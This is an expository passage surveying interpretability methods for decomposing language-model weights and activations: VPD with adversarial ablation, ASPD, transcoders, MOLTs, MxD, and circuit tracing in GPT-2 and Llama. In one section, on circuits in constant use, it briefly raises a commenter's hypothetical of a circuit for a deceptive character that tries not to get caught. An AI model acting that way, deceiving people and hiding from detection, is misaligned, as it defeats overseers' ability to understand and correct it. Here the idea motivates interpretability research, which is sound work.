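A toy model is most useful when its correct decomposition can be derived from its equations. For example, simple algebra limits how far a correct decomposition can split the identity matrix. Testing a method on this matrix can therefore reveal faults that would be hard to spot in a language model, where no one knows the right components. The compressed-computation model's supposed answer came from the task, not from such a derivation, so two methods could agree on 100 parts in the input matrix without showing that those parts were correct.

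Failure on a small toy model also doesn't always mean that a method will fail on larger models. Braun and colleagues found APD easier to tune on larger toy models, and they suspect that small ones are unusually hard because having fewer dimensions causes more interference between features. Some of APD's fragility might therefore have disappeared in larger models, although its memory requirements would have remained a problem.

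Larger networks also have complications that these tests omit. The toy inputs mostly switch on independently, while properties of real text often occur together, such as "begins with S" and "is the word *short*". Language models can also contain backups that take over when another part is missing. If either of two subcomponents could produce the output alone, SPD could give the first an importance of 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Both answers would pass its test, so even a perfectly trained decomposition might not be unique.

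## Parameter decomposition of a language model with adversarial ablation

The random masks in Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) can miss rare but harmful combinations of removals, and nobody had used SPD to decompose a whole language model over ordinary text. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published a successor, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). It keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and predicted importances, but also searches for the masks that do the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand them. They applied it to all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model.

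Goodfire, the company that led the work, says in its plain-language *Paper Summary* that a good subcomponent has a specific role, and that its presence or absence makes no difference on inputs where that role isn't needed.

### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

Suppose that on some input, subcomponent A adds 3 to a token's logit, the score from which the model computes the token's probability, and subcomponent B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together would accept a decomposition that gives A and B an importance of zero. But removing B alone raises the logit by 3, which multiplies the token's odds by about 20. VPD requires every combination of removals to leave the output unchanged, so A and B both count as important.

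SPD already approximates this rule with random masks. If the masks on A and B are r₁ and r₂, the logit shifts by 3(r₁ − r₂). With random masks between 0 and 1, the chance of a shift larger than 2.7 in either direction is only 1%. Random sampling becomes even less likely to find the worst case as such pairs accumulate. With 20 pairs acting on one logit, the most harmful masks shift it by 60, while random masks typically shift it by about 5.5, so training would almost never come close to the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues report that when they trained without an adversary, an optimiser could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than a random one.

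The paper also uses a deliberately spurious decomposition to show what the rule excludes. For each training input, this decomposition has an invented component that produces the right output on that input by itself. The component has an importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. A final component equals the original weights minus all the invented components, and has an importance of 0 on every input. The components sum to the original weights, and each training input needs only one of them to produce the right output. But the decomposition is just a lookup table of the training data. Anyone could build it without looking inside the network, and it doesn't explain what the network does with a new input.

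A network with a single weight of 2 illustrates the fault. For ten training inputs, the lookup table could have ten components of 2 and an eleventh of −18, which sum to 2. Each input's own component gives the right answer for that input. But if the other ten may be present in any combination, the effective weight can be anything from −16 to 20. The correct decomposition, a single component of 2, does not have this problem.

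The rule also lets an analyst combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the output on one input and a second set accounts for the output on another, the two sets together must give the right output on both inputs, because any components found in only one set are unneeded on the other set's input. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build up from single inputs to whole behaviours in this way.

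### How VPD chooses its masks

One training step has five parts:

1. Run the original model on a batch of text, and record its output and the activations that enter each weight matrix.
2. Use a second network to predict an importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent at every token position.
3. Compute two sets of masks with SPD's formula, m = g + (1 − g)r. In one set the values of r are random, and in the other an adversary chooses them.
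4. Run the model with each set of masks, and measure the KL divergence between its output and the original output.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce the losses.

The adversary uses gradient ascent to move each r in the direction that increases the divergence, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Suppose A and B both have an importance of zero, and r starts at 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. The logit is then 0.3 too high. Raising A's r or lowering B's makes the error larger, so further steps push them towards 1 and 0, the worst combination. If training raises the importance of A and B to 1, the adversary can no longer affect them, because their masks stay at 1 whatever r is.

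Starting a new search on every batch would take too much computation, so during training VPD carries the values of r over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per step. This could in principle leave the adversary stuck with weak ablations, so for evaluation Bushnaq and colleagues start a new search on each batch and run it for more steps.

The evaluation also limits the adversary by forcing it to use the same masks across a whole batch. This lets it exploit systematic faults but makes it hard to exploit the accidental noise of a single text. In theoretical models of superposition, circuits that an input does not use still add a little noise to the output. Suppose 50 such circuits each add 0.1 and another 50 each subtract 0.1. The noise cancels, but an unrestricted adversary could remove the second group and shift the output by 5. Counting all 100 circuits as important would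 make the description much longer for little benefit. How robust a decomposition should be remains an open question.

VPD masks a random subset of the weight matrices at a time. SPD had a separate loss that masked one layer at a time, which required running the model once for each matrix. Masking a random subset covers a wider variety of cases in a single run.

The network that predicts the importances has also grown. In SPD, each subcomponent had a small network that took a single dot product as input. VPD uses one transformer that takes the activations entering all 24 matrices and attends to every position, including later ones. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. With this information, it can predict that a subcomponent matters in one context and not in another. But an analyst cannot tell from a subcomponent's two directions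 when it matters, and has to rely on a large network that nobody has interpreted.

### Five losses and a residual

VPD's training objective is a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Change in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output under the adversary's masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Subcomponents needed at each position | 0.0002 |
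| Frequency | Subcomponents needed at many positions | 0.0001 |
| Residual | Weights that the subcomponents leave out | 10,000,000 |

Both reconstruction losses are meant to make the decomposition mechanistically faithful. The random one also keeps training from stalling early and from focusing on the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones.

The residual makes the decomposition exact. For each weight matrix W, it is the difference

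$$\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

so the subcomponents and the residual always sum to the original matrix. VPD fixes the residual's importance at zero and masks it like any other unneeded part. The model must therefore behave the same with the residual present, absent or partly present, which discourages training from hiding useful computation there. A residual can have a high rank and so hold something much more complicated than a subcomponent, which is why VPD also penalises the mean square of its entries.

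At the end of training, the mean square of the residual's entries was small but not zero, at 0.0000024. Multiplied by its loss weight of ten million, it made up about 24.0 of the total loss of 24.6. The decomposition must therefore include the residual to match the model's parameters exactly, although leaving it out raised the model's cross-entropy loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

The importance loss sums gᵖ over the importances g of all subcomponents at all positions. Training starts with p = 2 and lowers it steadily to 0.4. At the start, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, which makes the optimisation easier. By the end it adds about 0.4, so small importances must fall to zero unless they reduce the other losses enough to offset this penalty.

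VPD also corrects a fault in SPD, whose importances could fall slightly below zero and produce negative masks. In the toy model with 50 neurons, SPD had split the output matrix into about 100 parts when the penalty was too strong. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that most of the spurious splitting disappeared when they kept the importances from going negative.

### What the frequency penalty prevents

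A rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated circuits. If both write in the same direction U but read different directions V₁ and V₂, their sum is U(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ, which also has rank one. If the first circuit matters at 7 positions in a batch and the second at 8 others, the importance loss is 15 whether VPD combines or separates them, so this loss does not favor separating them.

The frequency loss does. Before averaging over positions, it equals

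$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c),$$

where $s_c$ is the sum of gᵖ over the batch for subcomponent c. When every importance is 0 or 1, $s_c$ is just the number of positions at which the subcomponent is active. The combined subcomponent costs 15 × log₂ 16 = 60. The two separate ones cost 7 × log₂ 8 = 21 and 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4, for a total of about 46. The lower cost rewards separation.

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the failure with a theoretical model in which layers of width 21 carry 64 circuits. The circuits fall into eight groups, and each group sums to a rank-one matrix. Only one circuit is active at a time, so without the frequency loss, using more than eight parts would not improve VPD's training objective. They also saw signs of the failure in some of their decompositions, where a subcomponent had one role when its dot product with the activation was strongly positive and an unrelated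 role when it was strongly negative.

On its own, the frequency loss would also reward splitting a single circuit into copies for different inputs. The any-combination rule discourages this, because leaving one copy in place where another is already active would double the effect. Two separate circuits satisfy the rule, because neither is needed on inputs where only the other matters.

Description length gives one justification for the logarithm, since a part that is used often needs more precise weights to keep the total error low. Bushnaq and colleagues say they settled on the formula largely by trial and have no general measure of how simple a part is. The penalty also has not removed every mixture. One subcomponent that matters for female names also matters in a range of other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

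### The decomposed model

The target model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a public collection of text that includes code and scientific papers. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each attention layer has six heads.

Each layer has six weight matrices: the attention layer's query, key, value and output matrices, and the MLP's two matrices. VPD decomposed all 24 but left out the embedding table. The next table shows how many subcomponents VPD started with, how many were still alive at the end, and how many were active at a typical token position. A subcomponent counts as alive if its average importance exceeded one in a million.

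| Layer | At the start | Alive | Active per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

About 2% of the living subcomponents are therefore active at any one position. Starting with more subcomponents did not lead VPD to use more.

Like SPD, VPD can use more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns, but in this model it mostly used fewer. If all 24 matrices have full rank, singular value decomposition would split them into 24 × 768 = 18,432 pieces, almost twice the number of living subcomponents. The query matrix of layer 1 has 768 rows and columns but only 15 living subcomponents. Unless its rank is very low, most of the matrix lies in dead subcomponents and the residual, which VPD treats as unnecessary on ordinary text. That would be a large simplification,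 if the tests that remove those parts are reliable.

Decomposing a two-layer model trained on simple stories gave cleaner parts, though on a much narrower range of text. *Weights Read and Write Features* reports that VPD's parts are uninterpretable in models larger than the four-layer one.

### Splitting attention scores into pairs

Attention is where VPD offers something that SAEs and transcoders have struggled to provide. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position or from the current one. Their dot product is the attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that determine how much information the head takes from each position. VPD writes both the query matrix and the key matrix as sums of subcomponents, so the score becomes a sum over pairs:

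$$Z^h_{t,t'} = \sum_{c,c'} (V_c \cdot x_t)\,\big((U_c^h)^\top R\, U_{c'}^h\big)\,(V_{c'} \cdot x_{t'}).$$

Here c runs over the query subcomponents and c′ over the key subcomponents. The first factor is what the query subcomponent reads at the current position t, and the last is what the key subcomponent reads at position t′. The middle factor is a fixed number for each head h and each distance between t and t′. It depends on distance because this model encodes position by rotating queries and keys with the matrix R.

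The readings are the same for all heads, and only the middle factor differs. Suppose the query reading is 2, the key reading is 3, and the middle factor at a distance of one token is 0.5 in one head and 0.1 in another. The pair adds 3 to the score in the first head and 0.6 in the second. An analyst can delete one pair's term and see which part of the attention pattern disappears. The terms add up in the scores but not in the final attention, because the softmax normalizes across positions, so one pair's effect on the final attention depends on all the others.

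**Attention to the previous token.** One head in layer 1 places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend to it. Researchers usually call the first head a previous-token head and treat it as the single unit that carries out the behaviour.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each the largest in its matrix. The query subcomponent is active on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. In the previous-token head and in other heads, the fixed factor between them is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. This makes sense for subcomponents that are nearly always active, because if both readings are roughly constant, their contribution to the attention score depends only on distance.

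Two interventions support this account. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent in the layer had no distinguishable effect. Deleting only the pair's term from the scores also eliminated attention to recent tokens in those heads. These results are much better evidence than the spread of the weights across heads, which Bushnaq and colleagues regard as weak evidence of a shared computation.

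It is less clear why the model uses several heads for this. The heads might all copy the same information, or each might copy something different. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads read from and write to, and found about as much overlap as between random matrices. This weakly suggests that the heads carry different information.

**Attention to punctuation and line breaks.** The same query subcomponent also works with another key subcomponent, which is active on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets, line breaks and common connecting words. This pair acts at longer distances, and its range varies between heads. It may help the model keep track of open brackets or lists. The evidence for this pair is weaker than for the previous-token pair because it comes from the fixed factors and from inspecting the pair's contributions on individual prompts.

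**"It is" and "there is".** Another query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It has a large reading on most of these verbs but is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before them. This is because, in the pairwise formula, a large query reading contributes to the score only if a matching key subcomponent also has a large reading somewhere earlier. Of the two matching key subcomponents, one responds to "it" and the other responds mainly to "there", but also to "here" and "it".

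This detector is crude and can link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Nearly all of its effect is in one head, with a little in another, so it is less widely distributed than the previous-token behaviour. A head can therefore be a reasonable unit for some computations, and the pairwise method can show which ones.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

With SPD, the analyst had to group subcomponents into full parameter components. VPD adds a procedure that clusters them after training, based on the minimum description length principle, which also motivated the first parameter-decomposition method.

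A group counts as active at a position if any of its members has an importance above 0.01. The cost of a grouping is

$$\sum_i s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha r_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the number of positions at which group i is active, k is the number of groups, and $r_i$ is the group's total rank. The term log₂ k is the number of bits needed to say which of the k groups is active. The second term represents the cost of describing the group's weights, and α sets how much that cost matters.

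Suppose there are 1,024 groups, α is 5, and two rank-one subcomponents are each active at 100 positions. If they stay separate, their description length is 2 × 100 × (10 + 5) = 3,000. If they are always active together, merging them reduces it to about 100 × (10 + 10) = 2,000. If they are never active together, the merged group is active at 200 positions and the description length rises to about 4,000. With these numbers, merging reduces the description length when the two are active together at more than 50 positions.

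The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It chooses each merge at random from those that give the lowest values of the objective, so that an early bad merge is less likely to lead to a poor final grouping. It continues until one group is left, then returns to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective.

This grouping only considers subcomponents that are active at the same position. In an induction head, the query and key subcomponents may be active at different positions, so the procedure could fail to group them. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. Most of their results therefore concern rank-one pieces of single matrices rather than the components spanning several layers that motivated parameter decomposition.

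Grouping subcomponents after training also makes the adversary stricter than necessary. If two subcomponents form one unneeded rank-two component, the adversary should only be able to scale them up and down together. VPD lets it mask them separately, which may force some subcomponents to count as important when the whole component is not. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this causes substantial problems, but grouping during training would avoid it.

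### Circuits that are nearly always in use

A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of VPD objected that the method seems to depend on each part mattering for only a small share of tokens, while the most important circuits may be useful on many. The commenter gave the example of a circuit for a deceptive character who tries not to get caught. This circuit might be active fairly rarely while a model trains on ordinary text, but much more often after later training if it were driving dangerous deception.

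Bushnaq and colleagues replied that the method can find parts the model constantly uses, citing the previous-token pair. They conceded that it would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position. In theory, it should be able to separate two frequently used circuits if their use is not perfectly correlated, because separating them would lower the training loss, but they did not know whether it could in practice.

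A simple calculation supports both the reply and the concession. Suppose two circuits are each needed at a fraction p of positions, independently of each other. A correct decomposition has 2p active subcomponents per position on average. A wrong one that mixes the two circuits needs both of its subcomponents whenever either circuit is needed, so it averages 2(2p − p²). The correct one therefore has 2p(1 − p) fewer. The difference is 0.5 at p = 50%, 0.18 at 90%, 0.02 at 99% and zero at 100%. It is the same at 90% as at 10%, so frequent use doesn't remove the incentive to separate the circuits unless that use is nearly constant.

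The frequency loss penalizes a subcomponent more heavily per position when it is active at more positions. A training batch has 64 passages of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. With the weights that Bushnaq and colleagues used, a subcomponent that is fully important at every position incurs a penalty of about 0.0017 per active position, compared with 0.0003 for one that is important at a single position. The previous-token pair remained despite this penalty, presumably because the output is worse without it.

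That pair is good evidence that VPD can find one computation in constant use, but not that it can separate several. The example of deception remains untested because the target model was trained only to predict text.

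## The case for decomposing weights and activations together

An SAE decomposes activations without reference to the weights, and VPD decomposes the weights while learning mainly from the model's final output. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) that the two decompositions should constrain each other. A weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and they think the activations that pass through it should determine which decomposition to use.

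The two-by-two identity matrix, for example, is the sum of two rank-one matrices that copy the input's horizontal and vertical coordinates. It is also the sum of two rank-one matrices that copy the input's components along the two diagonals. The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either decomposition. If every incoming activation lies along one diagonal or the other, the diagonal decomposition uses only one of its matrices per input, while the coordinate decomposition uses both.

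VPD would also choose the diagonals here, because it penalises the number of subcomponents needed on real text. Cao and colleagues also tie each subcomponent to a particular feature of the activations. Ideally, they would measure this tie by intervention. A subcomponent's write effect on a feature is how much removing the subcomponent changes the feature's coefficient, and the read effect is how much removing the feature changes the subcomponent's use. In a good decomposition, each subcomponent would have large effects for only a few features. But for one matrix of GPT-2 small they used 24,576 subcomponents and as many features, so measuring these effects directly would mean testing about 604 million pairs at every training step.

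### One sparse code for features and weights

Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD) replaces these tests with a fixed pairing, in which feature number c switches subcomponent number c on or off. For each token, it works as follows:

1. An encoder reads an activation r from the residual stream and produces a sparse code s.
2. A decoder reconstructs r from s, as in an SAE.
3. Each positive coefficient in s switches on the subcomponent with the same number. That subcomponent takes the dot product of its read direction v with x, the weight matrix's own input, and multiplies its write direction u by the result.
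4. Adding up these contributions gives an estimate of the matrix's output.

The estimate is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \mathbf{1}[s_c > 0]\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c.$$

Training minimises three terms, averaged over tokens:

$$\|Wx - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{act}}\,\|r - \hat{r}\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\,S(s).$$

The first term makes the active subcomponents reproduce the output of the matrix W. The second makes the code describe the activation well, and the third, S, penalises codes with many active coefficients. Cao and colleagues use a BatchTopK encoder with an average of 32 active coefficients per token, so they don't need S.

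A coefficient affects the weights only through its sign. If v · x is 2, the subcomponent contributes 2u whether the feature's coefficient is 0.3 or 3. This on/off switch has no useful gradient, so unless training substitutes an approximate one, only the second term of the objective can influence the code. The subcomponents would then have to fit whatever features best reconstruct the residual stream, which is weaker joint learning than one would expect from the objective.

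Cao and colleagues tried having the encoder read the matrix's own input, instead of the residual stream, at places inside an attention or MLP layer. Most subcomponents ended up active on only a few unrelated tokens. They suspect that a layer's internal activations carry too little information to support a varied set of features. For an attention layer's output matrix, the encoder reads the residual stream after the layer has added its output. The code there represents what the matrix has just written, so it cannot be a cause of the computation it switches on.

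### Learning from the matrix's own output

VPD measures the error its masks cause at the network's output, so its learning signal must pass back through every later layer. ASPD uses a local loss, which measures the error at the output of the matrix under study. It needs only the activations from a normal run of the model, while VPD has to run the model again with each set of masks. Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to single matrices in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they report much better interpretability than with VPD on the two larger models. Adding the local loss to VPD also raised its scores, though not to the level of ASPD.

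The switches are also easier to understand than VPD's importances. Each switch applies a threshold to one linear function of the residual stream at one position, whereas VPD computes its importances with a large transformer that takes the whole text as input.

However, a local loss rewards reproducing every part of the matrix's output, including parts that later layers may not use. Matching that output closely therefore doesn't show that the active subcomponents matter to the model. Ordinary SAEs have the same problem.

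### Is a transcoder a parameter decomposition?

Cao and colleagues show that ASPD becomes the kind of transcoder that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) if the encoder reads x, the activation term has zero weight, and each latent's encoder direction doubles as its read direction v. Leaving out constant offsets, subcomponent c is then on when v · x is positive, and it contributes

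$$\mathbf{1}[v_c \cdot x > 0]\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c.$$

They conclude that a transcoder is a parameter decomposition method. The algebra is correct, but the components of a parameter decomposition in the sense of APD and VPD should also sum to the weights. Only a few of them should be needed on each input, and the others should be able to be present or absent in any combination.

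A transcoder can be exact and sparse without decomposing the weights, as a network with a single weight of 1 shows. The network's output equals its input x, which can be positive or negative. A transcoder can reproduce it exactly with two latents, one with u = v = 1 for positive inputs and one with u = v = −1 for negative inputs. Only one is active at a time, so the code is as sparse as possible. But the products uv are both 1, so the two components sum to 2 instead of 1. They also fail the ablation test. At x = 3 the second latent is off, but if its component were present as an ordinary weight, it would double the output to 6.

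A residual of −1 would correct the sum. VPD also uses a residual and trains it to be small, but this one is as large as the original weight. The residual would also have to be removable, but at x = 3, adding it to the first component would reduce the output from 3 to 0.

The comparison is even looser for an ordinary transcoder, which imitates a whole MLP. An MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them, so the latents have no single matrix to sum to. The two methods also define sparsity differently. Braun and colleagues point out that a transcoder latent counts as active when its value passes a threshold, while a parameter component counts as active when it influences the output. A latent can therefore count as active even if no later layer uses what it writes.

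A transcoder therefore satisfies sparsity but not parameter faithfulness or free ablation. The shared form is still useful because it lets researchers apply training methods for activation dictionaries to weights, but calling a transcoder a "parameter decomposition" overstates what it does.

A trained transcoder may still recover parts of the original computation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this on a model built so that its MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. The transcoder's directions were 52.6% closer to the true ones, by cosine similarity, than those of an SAE trained on the same outputs. This is good evidence that predicting a layer's output from its input helps, though the model has exactly the form a transcoder assumes.

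Results on ordinary models are less favourable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that over half of the activations in late layers came from latents closely aligned with single MLP neurons. Only these latents corresponded reliably to something in the original MLP. The others did not match its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives showing how each output responds to a small change in each input.

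### Mixtures of linear transforms

A transcoder latent always writes the same direction, however the input varies. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace this fixed direction with a linear map. Their method, MOLT, approximates an MLP layer as

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\,U_t V_t x.$$

The factor with φ is a gate, and a sparsity penalty keeps it at zero for most transforms on any one token. The matrix $V_t$ compresses x into a few dimensions, and $U_t$ expands the result into a contribution to the layer's output. The penalty multiplies each gate by the overall size of $U_tV_t$, as an SAE's penalty multiplies each coefficient by the length of its direction.

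Decomposing weights and activations together could describe addition with fewer components. A transcoder that handles addition as a lookup table, as in the earlier example, needs 100 latents, one for each ordered pair of last digits. If the model places the ten digits around a circle, adding 9 is a rotation, which one rank-two transform can perform for every starting digit. Ten transforms, one for each digit added, could then replace the table.

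Lindsey and colleagues got their best results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by mixing transforms of different ranks. For every transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, and so on down to 16 of rank 32. At the same L0, even their smallest MOLTs had lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In a separate test on an 18-layer model, the Jacobians of MOLTs also matched those of the original MLP better than the Jacobians of transcoders did. A transcoder with 30 active latents has a Jacobian of rank at most 30, but the Jacobian of a MOLT with 30 active transforms can have a much higher rank.

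Comparing by L0 favors MOLTs, though, because the average rank in this mixture is about 83, so one active transform can do roughly as much as 83 rank-one latents. The higher-rank transforms also tend to be active more often. Lindsey and colleagues matched the total number of parameters but not the number active on each token. The lower error is therefore impressive as engineering, but it does not show that the description is shorter.

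Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a similar method, Mixture of Decoders (MxD), at about the same time. They start from the observation that K active transcoder latents can only write within a space of K dimensions, which makes a very sparse transcoder inaccurate. MxD uses full-rank maps instead. For their GPT-2 experiment, 21,490 separate decoder matrices would have needed about 51 billion parameters. MxD reduces this to 19 million by giving all the maps one shared matrix D and letting each rescale the coordinates of its output:

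$$W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n).$$

Oldfield and colleagues compared the methods on four models with up to 3 billion parameters. MxDs had a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders and performed about as well on probing and steering tasks. But the maps in an MxD act on a dense hidden layer, so knowing which map is active does not explain what that layer computed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms will have narrower and clearer roles, but have not tested this.

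| Method | What it approximates | Contribution of one active unit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | An MLP layer | A fixed direction, scaled |
| MOLT | An MLP layer | A low-rank map of the input |
| MxD | An MLP layer | A full-rank map of a dense hidden layer |
| ASPD | One weight matrix | A rank-one map of the matrix's input |

Mixtures of linear transforms (MOLTs) imitate a layer with functions of a different form instead of dividing its weights, so Bushnaq and colleagues class them with the activation-based methods. This section includes them because Lindsey and colleagues intend them to be used alongside SAEs. An SAE describes the features before and after a layer, and a MOLT describes how the layer turns one set into the other. So far, some transforms have performed recognisable computations, but others have added little, such as a "France" transform that carried the influence of a "France"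 feature on a "Paris" feature.

### A known circuit in GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, which predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads responsible. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the last group copies "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues did not identify which parts of each head's weights perform its function.

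Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small together, with 6,144 subcomponents in each and 442,368 in total. The query, key and value matrices of a layer share one set of switches, and its other three matrices share another, so there are only 147,456 distinct switches. Subcomponents with the same index in a layer's query and key matrices are therefore always active on the same tokens.

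In each type of head, they looked for the query and key subcomponents that contributed most to the attention step known from the earlier work. Heads are numbered by layer and position.

| Head | Attention step | Query subcomponents | Key subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, duplicate token | Second "John" to first "John" | "John" | "John" |
| 4.11, previous token | "went" to first "John" | Tokens after a name | Names |
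| 5.5, induction | Second "John" to "went" | Names | Tokens after a name |
| 8.6, S-inhibition | "to" to second "John" | Prepositions | Names and pronouns, especially repeated ones |
| 9.6, name mover | "to" to "Mary" | Prepositions and contexts around names | Names |
| 11.10, negative name mover | "to" to "Mary" | Prepositions and verbs | Names |

The previous-token head also relied on two pairs of subcomponents active on many kinds of tokens. Deleting the pair for names and the tokens after them had the largest effect on attention from "went" to "John", which suggests this head does more than attend to the previous token.

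The best evidence comes from deleting the identified subcomponents from the original query and key matrices and recomputing each head's attention. This eliminated the induction head's attention from the second "John" to "went" and greatly reduced the S-inhibition head's attention to the second "John". These edits show that the subcomponents affect where the heads attend, but Cao and colleagues don't report whether the model still answered "Mary".

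They also checked some of the labels on other text. To test the induction label, they gave the model the same 60 random tokens twice in a row and compared each subcomponent's activity on the two copies. The subcomponent they had linked to induction in head 5.5 had the fifth-highest score among those that read mainly or substantially from that head. In a similar test with shuffled repeats, the duplicate-token subcomponent in head 3.0 ranked first. These results are useful because they do not depend on the Mary and John prompt.

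The duplicate-token and induction subcomponents were among the strongest inputs to the S-inhibition head, as expected from the known circuit. The evidence for these links between heads is weaker. It is based on how active the subcomponents are and how well one's write direction aligns with the next one's read direction. The calculation also leaves out the normalisation step between layers.

Some steps remained too coarse to distinguish individual names. The induction head's key subcomponent represented "token after a name" rather than "token after John". The name-mover head had no subcomponent specific to "Mary", but it had one for women that promoted female names and suppressed male ones. This could explain the choice between Mary and John, but not a choice between Mary and Anna. Cao and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary might separate individual names. They did not study prompts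 with three different names and no repeats.

The search also relied on the earlier map of the circuit to choose which heads and positions to examine. The study shows that ASPD can add detail to a known circuit, but it does not test whether someone could find an unknown one with ASPD.

### The losses that ASPD leaves out

ASPD has no loss that makes its subcomponents sum to W, or that keeps the output correct when inactive subcomponents are left in place. It may therefore split features as an activation dictionary does. Suppose a weight of 1 passes on a value in texts about cats and in texts about dogs. If the encoder has a separate feature for each topic, ASPD can give each feature its own subcomponent of 1. The output is correct on every text, but the subcomponents sum to 2, and the split reflects the encoder's features rather than two parts of the weight.

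VPD's masks sometimes leave both copies on, which penalises such splits. ASPD's switches turn every inactive subcomponent off completely, so this penalty never arises in its training.

The missing losses also affect weight editing. In the cat and dog example, deleting both subcomponents from the original weight leaves 1 − 2 = −1, which reverses the computation instead of removing it. An edit to the weights applies to every token, including those on which ASPD had switched the subcomponent off. The attention edits in GPT-2 are still evidence that the chosen directions matter, but the size of the change need not equal the contribution of a real part of the weights. GPT-2 small also had many similar subcomponents for "token after a name", only a few of which mattered. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that feature splitting may be the reason.

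They left the losses out because of experiments on PD Transcoder, their transcoder version. They scored interpretability by intruder detection, in which a language model sees five examples and must find the one on which a unit is not active. On GPT-2 small, adding the parameter-sum loss lowered the score from 54% to 45%, and adding a random-ablation loss lowered it to 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. For VPD with the local loss, removing the ablation loss lowered the score on GPT-2 small but slightly raised it on the two larger models.

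The transcoder result is only weak evidence against the ablation loss itself. A transcoder uses the same direction to decide when a latent is on and what it reads, so turning on a latent that is off because its reading is strongly negative will usually do harm. The two latents in the single-weight example have this conflict. ASPD might satisfy the loss more easily because it separates what turns a part on from the direction it reads, but Cao and colleagues did not test the loss on ASPD. They still think the loss could provide independently editable parts and prevent feature splitting, and they leave adapting it to ASPD for later.

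## The case for using neurons or training sparse weights

All the methods described so far learn their units after the network has finished training, so the units may reflect the learning procedure as well as the network. Some researchers skip this step and trace circuits, the connected parts that carry out a behaviour, through the network's own neurons. Others train networks in which nearly every weight is zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to follow.

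### Measuring neurons in the right place

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work on circuits underrated neurons because it compared SAE latents with the coordinates of the MLP's output. The neurons are in the MLP's hidden layer, before its output matrix. Each neuron writes to nearly all of the output coordinates, so a behaviour that depends on one neuron can seem to depend on thousands of them. The nonlinearity also acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons during training.

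The main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation and measured m, the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. The score is

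$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the result when every unit is fixed. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything fixed and 4.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit fixed and the rest left running, so a good circuit scores close to 0.

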